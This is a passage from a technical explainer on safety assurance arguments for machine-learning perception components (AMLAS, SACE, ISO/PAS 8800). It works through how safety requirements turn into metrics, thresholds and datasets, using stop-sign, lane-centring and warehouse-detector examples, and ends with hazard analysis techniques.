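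In the second stage, engineers restate the allocated requirement as ML safety requirements. They need at least one for performance, such as a recall of 99.9%, and one for robustness, meaning that the model keeps performing when inputs differ somewhat from its training data. They also have to write down any assumptions that they discover while doing this. With the warehouse details filled in, the main parts of the two patterns look like this:

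| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 | Goal | The detector satisfies its allocated requirement in the loading bay |
| C1.1 | Context | A description of the loading bay |
| C1.4 | Context | The allocated requirement: report anyone who crosses the 2 m line within 0.2 seconds |
| A1.1 | Assumption | The system safety process identified the allocated requirement correctly |
| G2.1 | Goal | The model satisfies the allocated requirement |
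| J2.1 | Justification | Why the engineers turned the allocated requirement into 99.9% recall in all the bay's lighting |
| G2.2 | Goal | The model achieves 99.9% recall in all the bay's lighting |
| G2.3 | Goal | The recall requirement is a valid development of the allocated requirement |
| J2.2 | Justification | Why the chosen way of checking G2.3 is good enough |
| Sn2.1 | Solution | The results of that check |

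G2.1 needs both G2.2 and G2.3. The test result of 99.95% supports G2.2 but not G2.3, so if a team has only test results, its argument visibly lacks evidence for G2.3.

J2.1 can expose another kind of gap, because engineers use it to explain any part of the allocated requirement that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. In the warehouse, the engineers left out the 0.2-second limit when they wrote the recall requirement. The AMLAS guidance uses time limits as its example of this problem, because a model's speed depends on the hardware that runs it. The engineers would have to record the omission and test the speed on the real hardware.

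### Checking the translation

The AMLAS guidance names two common ways to support G2.3. In an expert review, people who know the field read the documentation and judge whether the ML safety requirements would produce the intended safe operation. In a simulation, engineers build a simulated system that obeys the requirements and observe what happens in a set of operating scenarios. They do not need a trained model, because they are testing the requirements on the assumption that the component meets them.

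Reviewers are well placed to catch ambiguous wording. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a road-sign detector the requirement that, where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, as Paterson and colleagues write in their version, but someone could read the sentence as allowing them in up to 99% of frames.

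A reviewer can also contribute facts that are not in the documents. For example, a night-shift worker could tell the warehouse engineers about the scooters. An expert in computer vision who had never visited the bay would probably accept the 2 m line, because the calculation behind it is correct for people who walk.

Simulation is better at revealing problems of timing and interaction. Suppose the engineers simulate people approaching at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. Everyone faster than 2 metres per second reaches the arm while it is still moving, even though the simulated detector reports them on time. The engineers can find this fault without thinking of scooters, provided they try speeds beyond those they expect. If they simulate only walking speeds, every run will end safely.

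They also have to decide which detector to simulate, since many detectors would meet the 99.9% requirement. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, which gives the detector two chances to detect a person within 0.2 seconds. If its misses are independent, it misses a person in both images once in a million entries, or about once every five and a half years at 500 entries a day. If it misses people because they wear grey overalls, it is likely to miss the same person in both images. The rate could then stay at one in a thousand entries, or one missed person every two days.

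Engineers learn more by simulating the worst detector that the requirement permits. For the AMLAS rule about bounding box size, that detector would draw no boxes, and the simulated car would soon hit a pedestrian. The next table applies both methods to the five warehouse faults.

| Fault | When expert review could find it | When simulation could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm throws its crate when it stops for a false alarm | A reviewer asks what happens to the crate | The simulator models loose crates, and the simulated detector gives false alarms |
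| Scooters are too fast for the 2 m line | A reviewer knows the night shift | The scenarios include speeds above 2 metres per second |
| Average recall hides the missed cleaning crew | A reviewer asks who the missed people are | The simulated misses fall on one group |
| Annotators labelled kneeling workers as background | A reviewer looks at the labels | Unlikely, because the simulated detector obeys the written requirement and never uses the labels |
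| 99.9% recall is too low | A reviewer multiplies the miss rate by 500 entries a day | The engineers count misses over many simulated days |

### The assumption about the system's requirements

AMLAS takes the system safety requirements as an input. In A1.1, engineers record the assumption that the system safety process identified the allocated requirements correctly. The argument therefore covers the translation from an allocated requirement to a model, but not the hazard analysis that produced the requirement. A team could complete all six stages properly and still produce a convincing safety case for a detector built to the wrong requirement.

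The AMLAS guidance states that engineers need to show that the allocated requirements are correct, but that this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. Readers can miss how much A1.1 covers because of its wording. In the diagram that Paterson and colleagues published in 2025, the box states only that the system safety process has identified the requirements. The word "correctly" appears in the accompanying text.

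In the warehouse, the error arises in AMLAS's first stage, when the engineers allocate a requirement to the detector and choose the 2 m line. This work is part of the method, but the argument only assumes that they did it correctly.

Second-stage validation could still catch the error, as the scooter simulation did, but it relies on the description of the bay in C1.1. If C1.1 mentions only workers on foot, the reviewers will be reading an incomplete description, and the simulation engineers may take their scenarios from it. Paterson and colleagues suggest that teams may need a separate argument for trusting such descriptions. They left these arguments out of the published pattern to keep it readable.

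Information can also flow back up to the hazard analysis. Engineers who use AMLAS have to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report any they find to the people responsible for the system's safety. They also monitor the component once it is in use. Online monitoring compares its performance with the ML safety requirements, so it would miss the scooter problem. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the setting that make the requirements unsuitable, such as the purchase of scooters.

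Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The design stages missed some hazardous conditions, which people noticed only during deployment. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. AMLAS gave the team a way to respond, and they re-evaluated their original hazard analysis.

Some teams do more than the argument requires. Festor and colleagues, as summarised by Paterson and colleagues, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis patients. They found the first two stages especially difficult. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment scenarios together and work out how the model's recommendations could contribute to them. This is hazard analysis, so A1.1 does not stop a team from questioning its inputs, but a team can complete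 the pattern without doing this work.

### Arguing that the hazards are complete

York's companion method for whole systems turns part of that assumption into a claim that engineers must support. The method, described in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), has eight stages. In the first four, engineers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, specify how the system must behave to stay safe, and derive its safety requirements from this. The remaining stages cover design, failures, operation outside the intended setting, and verification.

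In the SACE argument, a system is safe in its intended setting because engineers have sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios. The black square beside the list of scenarios means that the team must argue separately that the list is complete and correct. The team must also support a claim that its description of the setting covers everything that could affect safe operation. For the warehouse, it would have to explain why it believes it knows about everything that moves in the bay, including at night.

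McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, explain why SACE works with scenarios. The same robot would pose different hazards when helping residents in a retirement home than when assembling parts in a factory. They think a team can realistically identify hazards in complex settings only one scenario at a time, which leaves open whether the team has considered enough scenarios.

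They also describe two analyses that link SACE to AMLAS. In the first, engineers look for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision. In the second, they look for decisions that would be undesirable even if this picture were perfect. The second analysis would suit the scooter problem, because the arm cannot stop soon enough even though the detector picks up the rider on time.

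In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a sound safety process, which they do not describe, and they take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. They also leave out safety work after deployment. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) adds that SACE encourages teams to test a wide range of scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how. A team that has to show completeness may therefore not know how to do it.

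Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover hazards in more detail and use a notation of claims, arguments and evidence in which any claim without a justification counts as an assumption. Engineers have to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, first for the system and then for the learned component.

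Under G2.3 in AMLAS, engineers check that an ML safety requirement is valid by comparing it with the requirement above it. The Adelard templates use "valid" in a stronger sense for system requirements, because engineers have to show that these requirements make the system's risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that false assumptions about people's behaviour, such as that pedestrians always use the crossings, can undermine this claim, and the 2 m line depends on an assumption of this kind.

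To support the claim that the ML requirements are complete, engineers must understand every way the component can contribute to a hazardous event. They then trace each contribution to the data, training constraints or functions that deal with it. If thrown crates were on the list of hazards, the engineers would see that no requirement limited false alarms. Otherwise, every listed hazard could have a matching requirement and the fault would remain.

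The Adelard templates therefore include a separate argument about the hazard analysis, with six claims. Three concern what goes into the analysis:

- The criteria for judging risk are adequate.
- The method of analysis is appropriate.
- The analysts are suitably qualified and experienced.

The others concern what comes out of it:

- The analysis identifies all relevant scenarios.
- It identifies all credible causes.
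- It identifies all potential controls.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to demonstrate and ask teams to show that they have used all reasonable means. For the claim about scenarios, they suggest evidence such as minutes of review meetings, simulation results and incident reports. Assessors using a maturity scale might accept much the same evidence. An assurance argument makes the claim of completeness explicit, but the evidence is still mostly about who looked for hazards and how thoroughly.

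### ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has also adopted assurance arguments for AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a clause on assurance arguments, including how to evaluate them, and another on deriving AI safety requirements. It sets out principles for building an argument for each project. The reason, quoted in slides by the engineering consultancy Critical Systems Labs, is that it was not considered possible to prescribe in detail what a product or process needs for an acceptably low risk from AI.

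Hawkins summarises the rules on requirements in his road-sign example. Engineers must aim for a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements. They must trace each requirement to a possible cause of poor performance or to something above it, such as an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario. They must then explain why the refined requirements are reasonable. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle.

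ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements allocated to the AI system, much as AMLAS does for an ML component. In Hawkins's example, these requirements come from an analysis of the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF). The final validation confirms that the AI system meets them once it is in the vehicle. If the vehicle analysis was wrong, an AI system could pass this validation and still be unsafe. A manufacturer therefore needs an argument about the vehicle's hazards as well as one about the AI system. ISO has since listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

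### Challenging a written assumption

An assurance argument puts assumptions in writing, which helps because people can only challenge assumptions they know about. The cards that Lavin and colleagues use with their readiness levels also record assumptions, but GSN shows which claims depend on each one. If A1.1 is false, G1.1 loses its support even though G2.2 and G2.3 may both be true.

An argument can also make a correction easier to notice. When the warehouse team moved its line from 2 m to 4.5 m and repeated its tests, the average maturity score ended up the same as before. In a GSN argument, the team would have to rewrite the allocated requirement in C1.4 and reconsider the evidence for the goals that depend on it. Anyone who compared the two versions would see that the requirement had changed.

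But reviewers may simply accept what is written. A1.1 is part of the AMLAS pattern, so almost the same sentence appears in every safety case that follows the pattern, and reviewers may soon stop noticing it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems? (2018)* lists published criticisms of safety cases, including weak guidance, dependence on a good regulatory culture, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

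More seriously, engineers can write down only the assumptions they notice. Someone who had never imagined a scooter in the bay would probably not write "everyone in the bay walks". They would write that the line is 2 m outside the arm's reach and show a correct calculation. The argument would then contain A1.1 but no statement about speed for anyone to dispute.

Arguments have this advantage only if reviewers do more than read the document. They should begin by asking for the argument that supports A1.1, which ought to be in the safety case for the whole system. If nobody has written one, reviewers should treat A1.1 as an open question and withhold approval of G1.1.

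They also need to turn A1.1 into statements that someone could find to be false. The numbers in the requirement help. The arm stops one second after a person crosses the 2 m line, so the requirement works only if nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s. A reviewer can work this out without having heard of the scooters, and can examine the other parts of the requirement in the same way, for example by asking what must be true about the missed 0.1% for that rate to be acceptable.

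Reviewers then have to check these statements in the bay. They could measure how fast people move on each shift and ask the staff what the measurements might have missed. They need to be independent enough to stop the release if the findings are unwelcome. They also need to arrange another check whenever the bay changes.

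## Turning a safety requirement into a metric, a threshold and a dataset

A reviewer can challenge a number in a requirement only after finding out where it came from. Under AMLAS, engineers should justify how they turned each allocated requirement into properties of a model, but few published examples show the steps. Two papers show some of these steps, one for a stop-sign detector and the other for a camera system that keeps a car in its lane. The worked examples and checks below are not from either paper, except for the results credited to them.

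### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs that an automated car is allowed to miss in 1,000 miles. Engineers could set this limit by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this limit by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the engineers then work out how many of those frames must contain a detection for the car to respond. They also need to know the distance at which the detector must find the sign, which depends on the car's speed and how well it brakes on a bad road.

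The paper describes these steps without putting numbers to them and arrives at three requirements.

| Label | Requirement | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m | The car drives into a junction without stopping |
| SR2 | Report a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames | The car stops for no reason and another hits it from behind |
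| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position | The car obeys a sign meant for other traffic |

Paterson and colleagues then restate all three as a single ML safety requirement that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90.

To calculate this metric, engineers compare the boxes that the detector draws with the boxes that annotators drew. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real signs. Each detection comes with a confidence score. If engineers accept detections with lower scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve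 of precision against recall:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, or 0 if the detector never reaches that recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes, so it equals AP when stop signs are the only class.

### What a score of 0.90 guarantees

Precision cannot exceed 1, so AP cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. An AP of 0.90 therefore guarantees a recall of at least 0.90, while SR1 requires 0.95.

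Suppose 80% of the sign images in a test set show near signs and 20% show far ones. The detector finds 99% of the near signs and 70% of the far ones, so its overall recall is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.932. If it makes no false detections, its AP is also 0.932. It passes the ML safety requirement but fails SR1. Most of its misses are far signs, which the car needs to detect early to stop in time.

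Raising the AP threshold to 0.95 would fix this example but not the underlying problem, because AP averages over every possible confidence setting and the car uses only one. Suppose a detector has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.85, and a precision of 0.75 from there to a recall of 1. Its AP is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.96, which passes. But if the engineers have to accept only high-confidence detections to satisfy SR2, the car will run with a recall of 0.85.

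Precision also depends on the share of test images that contain a sign. If a detector finds 95% of stop signs and gives a false detection in just under 1% of the frames without one, its precision is about 0.99 when half of the test frames contain a sign. When one frame in a hundred does, which may be closer to ordinary driving, false detections slightly outnumber correct ones and precision is about 0.49. The detector behaves the same in both cases, so a precision threshold of 0.90 is meaningful only for a stated mix of images.

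SR3 is stated in metres, but IoU is a ratio of areas in an image. Suppose the car judges distance from the size of the box, and the detector draws a box 10% too narrow and 10% too short around a sign 80 m away. The IoU is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above 0.5, but the car will estimate the distance as 80 / 0.9, or about 89 m. That is an error of about 9 m, and SR3 allows only 1.2 m.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs a justification. They propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. As worded, this check would establish that a detector good enough for SR3 is good enough for the metric. For safety, engineers need to show the reverse, that every position error above 1.2 m counts as a failure under the metric. The box that is 10% too small is a counterexample to that claim.

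### Missing the same sign in every frame

SR1 has its own weakness, because it limits the percentage of missed frames although it was derived from a number of missed signs. Suppose a car approaches each sign at 20 m/s and its camera records ten frames a second. It then records one frame every 2 m, or 40 frames in the last 80 m. A test set with 1,000 signs therefore has 40,000 frames, and SR1 allows the detector to miss 2,000 of them. Suppose also that the car takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 70 m to stop.

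| How the 2,000 misses fall | Signs never detected | Signs detected too late to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two scattered frames for each of the 1,000 signs | 0 | 0 |
| All 40 frames for 50 signs | 50 | 0 |
| The first 10 frames for 200 signs | 0 | 200 |

All three detectors find signs in exactly 95% of frames. The first is safe by this measure, but the second misses one in every 20 stop signs. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 40 frames would be 0.05⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵², which engineers could ignore.

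But misses tend to cluster, as with the grey overalls in the warehouse. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car in a public driving dataset that a detector had followed for some time, lost for three frames and then found again. Motro and Ghosh blame the distance and the car's black paint, which absorbs the light from a laser scanner. If misses were independent and happened 5% of the time, three in a row would happen once in 8,000 attempts. They calculate that after such a gap, tracking software that treats misses as independent lowers its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to about 0.11. If the software allows for persistent misses, the estimate is 0.875.

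Newer detectors have the same problem. *Following the Flow* (2026), which concerns small objects filmed by cameras that record changes in brightness, found that existing detectors often produced short bursts of hits separated by long gaps. It measures the longest run of misses for each object, which would expose the 50 missing stop signs.

### A limit for each encounter

Engineers can also start from a limit on missed signs and keep it throughout. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system takes 12 images during each approach and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of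 a miss in one image and misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai finds that the failure probability reaches the limit when p is about 0.124, and he requires p to be at most 0.1, or a recall of at least 0.9. At p = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000 approaches, a quarter of what the assessment allows.

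The derivation also gives a minimum dataset size. Pai uses a standard statistical bound on the gap between measured and true error rates to conclude that the team needs at least 26,393 independent images. But 12 images of the same sign are not independent. If they all provide essentially the same evidence, the team needs 26,393 approaches, or more than 300,000 images.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are correlated, but argues that engineers can assume independence when setting the requirements as long as they verify them with realistic, correlated images. This works only if they also test the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A detector that misses either all 12 images of a sign or none can have a recall of 0.9 and miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the team would need about 15,000 independent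 approaches with no missed signs. An airport could supply that many, although it would take a lot of taxiing.

### Errors that matter more than others

The missed frames in these examples are all the same kind of error, but a detector's errors can also differ in how dangerous they are. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed limit sign is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one. Standard metrics weight both misses equally.

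In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two wrong boxes for a truck ahead. Both have the same IoU and position error, but one places the truck too far away, which could lead the car to brake late. Their alternative score rewards a box if it covers the whole object as seen from the car and does not place the object's near side too far away. They had earlier compared several metrics with the collision rate of a simulated car. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a combined score that included their own.

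So mAP carries some information about safety, and improving it would often make the car safer. *EPSM* (2025) similarly reports that another safety score agreed with ordinary metrics in most scenarios. In one of its comparisons, precision and recall averaged between 0.82 and 0.90 and varied little, while the safety score for objects averaged about 0.7 and fell to 0.02 in the worst case. Both studies tested safety scores they had proposed themselves, and a simulated collision rate depends on the simulated driver. But they agree that an average can look good while individual scenes are dangerous, and the hazard analysis is about those scenes.

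### The lane-centring study

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical values for a longer chain of components. A camera films the road, a trained model detects the lane markings, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at 31 m/s in a lane 3.7 m wide.

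| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The probability that the error in lateral position stays above 0.66 m for longer than 143 frames in a row is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy is at least 0.889 |
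| Model | Recall is above 0.910 and precision is above 0.995 |
| Model | The average mean squared error of correct detections is below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that are correct, including decisions that no marking is present. The paper is short and defers its full derivations to later work, so some of the missing steps may be justified. It includes enough of the working to check several of the numbers.

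The 0.66 m limit is plausible. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.7 m lane has 0.95 m on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. The paper treats 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. The car's estimate of its position may therefore be wrong for 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m.

To get from 143 frames to an error rate, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors persist. An error has probability P in the first frame, and a growth factor of 1.05 makes it more likely in each following frame. They require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and conclude that P must be below 0.027. The paper does not print the formula, but multiplying the probabilities for all the frames reproduces the result:

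∏ P · 1.05ⁱ = P¹⁴³ · 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, for i = 0 to 142, which gives P ≈ 0.027

The factors exceed 1 after about frame 74, and the last is more than 27. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the second half of the product is meaningless. Capping the factors at 1 would allow P to be about 0.24. The mistake therefore makes the bound stricter than the model justifies, which is not dangerous in itself. But the size of the change shows how much the result depends on what engineers assume about consecutive errors.

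| Assumption about errors in consecutive frames | Highest error rate that keeps 143 in a row below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.86 |
| Each is 5% more likely than the last, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.24 |
| Each is 5% more likely than the last, with no maximum | 0.027 |
| Once an error starts, it lasts for all 143 frames | 0.0000000006 |

The paper gives no evidence for the factor of 1.05. It handles the last row separately and requires engineers to eliminate systematic failures during development and to repeat the safety process if they find a reproducible one in validation. That is sensible, but they first have to find the failure, and a high average accuracy will not help them find it.

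The next step is harder to accept because the required accuracy is 0.889, whereas an error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. The requirement therefore allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times the bound. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the bound against other protections in the system and the results of offline validation, but they do not show how this leads to 0.889.

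The paper then uses 0.027 again to derive recall and precision, so it sets two different limits on the same errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 frames contain a lane marking and the model has exactly the recall and precision in the table. It misses 81 markings and reports about 4 that do not exist, for an error rate of about 0.085. The model therefore meets the accuracy requirement of 0.889 but exceeds the error bound of 0.027.

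The recall and precision figures also depend on a second limit. The model must not go 94 consecutive frames without reporting a marking, and the paper concludes from this that at most 79.8% of frames may have no reported marking. This calculation seems to treat the frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Applying the paper's growth factor would reduce the maximum from 79.8% to about 8%.

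The units also don't obviously match. The perception requirement is a probability per hour, but the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ limit applies to a stretch of 143 frames. An hour of driving contains about 2,500 separate stretches, so the limit adds up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is more than 300 times the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ in the perception requirement, so some other part of the car would have to reduce the risk for the requirement to be met.

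The last model requirement replaces a limit on distance with an average. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so its unit is square metres, but the paper gives the threshold as 0.66 m. If the detected markings are always 0.8 m from their true positions, the mean squared error is 0.64 square metres, so the model passes even though the car breaks the 0.66 m limit in every frame.

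Squaring the threshold to get 0.44 would catch that model but not every dangerous one. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.3 m in 1,350 frames and by 1.5 m in the next 150. Its mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.306, well below 0.44, even though its error exceeded 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row.

Shahbeigi and colleagues had a way to prevent this, because their template for component requirements has slots for the number of consecutive inputs and the probability of failure. Their model requirements omit both, so a developer who reads only "accuracy at least 0.889" would not know that the number of consecutive inputs matters.

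Averages are practical because a team can measure accuracy in an afternoon, whereas a manufacturer would need about 640 million hours of driving without a failure to be 95% confident, by testing alone, of a failure rate below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the team could also use the same recorded drives to list every run of frames in which the error exceeds 0.66 m. This would not establish that the failure rate is that low, but a run of 120 frames would be a warning sign that the average does not show.

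### Datasets as specifications

Developers train and test a model on examples, so a metric and threshold mean little until someone decides which examples to collect. Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements for the stop-sign detector, covering relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and describe how a team might show that it had met each one. The last column of the table adds a question a reviewer could ask.

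| Data requirement | How the team meets it | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The images represent those from the car's camera | They come from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Was it mounted at the same height and angle? |
| All the signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and the team removes irrelevant signs | German traffic drives on the right, so are the remaining signs on the wrong side of the road? |
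| Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | The team trains its annotators and checks a random sample | Do annotators agree on where a hidden edge is? |
| There are equal numbers of images of each sign in the Highway Code | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed limit signs | Does the car need to tell the merged signs apart? |
| There are images for every viable combination of listed conditions | The team adds synthetic images of heavy rain | Does synthetic rain affect the detector as real rain does? |

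A dataset can satisfy the wording of a data requirement but miss its purpose, as the filtered German images do. They contain only signs that exist in the UK, as required, but the detector may have learned to expect signs on the right. Testing it on images from the same source would not reveal this.

The last requirement in the table concerns coverage of the operational design domain. The paper lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which are not viable. One image of each viable combination would satisfy the requirement as written, but would give little evidence of how the detector performs in those conditions.

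A second ML safety requirement extends the mAP of 0.90 "over the features and ranges of variability" in this list. A developer could read this as applying to each combination separately or to all of them together. Suppose 5% of the images show heavy fog, and the detector scores 0.2 on those and 0.95 on the rest. The average weighted by number of images is about 0.91, so the detector passes if the requirement applies to all combinations together, but falls far short in heavy fog if it applies to each one.

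*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing this ambiguity by attaching a stated set of conditions to every performance requirement. The paper applies this to camera faults such as scratches, misalignment and ageing electronics. Experts decide which faults matter and divide each into a few states, such as no scratch, a tolerable scratch and one that impairs detection. The framework then lists the feasible combinations within each of five groups of faults, giving grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations.

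Each row of a grid becomes a condition under which the detector must perform, so a reviewer can see what the engineers considered. But the five grids have 252 rows in total, and combining faults from different groups would produce about 80 million. A team that keeps the groups separate may not test a scratched lens in low light. The underlying list of faults also omits reflections that create ghost objects. The proposal is a position paper and has not yet shown that experts find more faults with such grids than without them.

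Even a complete grid covers only the conditions chosen for its rows and columns. The stop-sign list, for example, has no entry for snow, and adding more images for its 1,728 combinations would not reveal the omission. Engineers in the car industry seem to find it difficult to decide what the data should cover. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, a study based on ten expert interviews and a workshop, found that practitioners lacked both guidelines for selecting data and metrics for whether it had the right variety.

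### What a label definition fixes

The specification must also include a rule for what annotators should count as the right answer. The stop-sign team tells them to draw a box around the whole sign, even if a branch hides half of it. Under this rule, a detector that draws a perfect box around the visible half gets an IoU of 0.5, whereas it would get 1 if annotators marked only what is visible. Neither rule is wrong in general, but a car that judges distance from the size of the box needs the whole sign, because a smaller box makes the sign seem further away.

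SR1 applies to stop signs "on the planned path of the vehicle", but under the data requirements, annotators do not have to record which signs those are. A stop sign that faces a side road gets the same label as one that faces the car. If the detector reports the side-road sign, the metric counts the detection as a success, and the car may brake for a sign that does not apply to it. Another component could compare the sign's position with the route, but that component would need its own requirement.

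In the lane study, Shahbeigi and colleagues define a lane marking as at least 30 cm long, to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint that the model might otherwise report as markings. They describe this as the minimum length of a standard broken marking and expect to refine it after testing. A highway engineer could check the figure without knowing anything about neural networks.

Testers also need to define a miss. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) gives the example of a detector that detects an object in every frame but one. A tester could count the gap as a miss, or ignore it if it makes no difference to the driving. The checklist also covers whether testers should allow for computing time. If they match each detection to the moment the camera took the image, a slow detector will score as well as a fast one. Two teams with different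 definitions could therefore report different recalls for the same detector without either being wrong.

These definitions all concern the object that engineers want to detect, but a label can also stand for a different quantity. For example, developers of a health care program used the cost of care to represent how much care the patients needed.

### Checking the working

Pai's aviation example came partly from checking a 2024 safety assessment of the same braking system by Dmitriev and colleagues. Pai found that the assessment treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, although an alert can be missing while the system is running normally. He also considered its statistical justification weak. It allowed the detector to miss a sign in 19% of images and required 5 detections in 12 images. By Pai's formula, such a detector would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, which is twice the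 limit.

He could find this because the earlier paper gave its fault tree, distribution and thresholds. If it had given only the detector's required recall of 0.81, readers could not have redone the calculation.

The lane study includes a table that links every requirement on the model to a requirement above it and to a paragraph of justification, so an assessor who checked only for traceability would find no gaps. But one of those paragraphs contains the conflict between 0.027 and 0.889, which a reader has to do the calculation to notice. In an AMLAS argument, the same paragraph could fill the justification box and make the diagram look complete despite the conflict.

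The checker needs to understand both statistics and driving conditions. A statistician could spot the factors above 1 and ask why the engineers treated some frames as independent and others as correlated, while a driver might be more likely to ask about snow. Teams should also give the checker the original limit, such as the acceptable number of missed signs, and ask for the most dangerous model that would still pass. The 50 invisible stop signs and the constant error of 0.8 m are both examples, and neither requires a trained model or any images.

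## Finding hazards for which no requirement was written

Engineers can recalculate a threshold only if a written requirement contains it. In the warehouse, no requirement limited false alarms, because the engineers hadn't thought of the arm throwing its crate. To find a hazard like this, they have to search the whole system for ways it could hurt someone, and hazard analysis gives them a procedure for doing so.

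The analysis lists the hazards, the harm each could cause, and how each could arise. Engineers turn each hazard into a system safety requirement by stating its opposite, such as "the arm must not move while a person is within its reach", and then allocate part of that requirement to the learned component.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry uses more than 100 safety analysis techniques, but analysts apply only a few regularly. The techniques differ mainly in where the search for hazards begins.

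### Starting from failures and deviations

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component of a system could fail, along with the causes and effects. They rate how severe each effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, then combine the ratings into a risk priority number. If the warehouse engineers use scales from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings, a dirty camera lens with a severity of 9, a likelihood of 4 and a detection difficulty of 5 scores 180, so they would deal with it before a failure that scores 60.

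Fault tree analysis instead starts with an unwanted event, such as the arm hitting a worker, and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Both techniques suit systems where accidents happen because something breaks. When the arm hits a scooter rider, every part has worked as designed, so an analyst who checks each component for failures will find none.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from deviations instead. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each intended function of the system. If the warehouse team applied "more" to people's approach speed, it would have to say what happens when a person arrives faster than expected.

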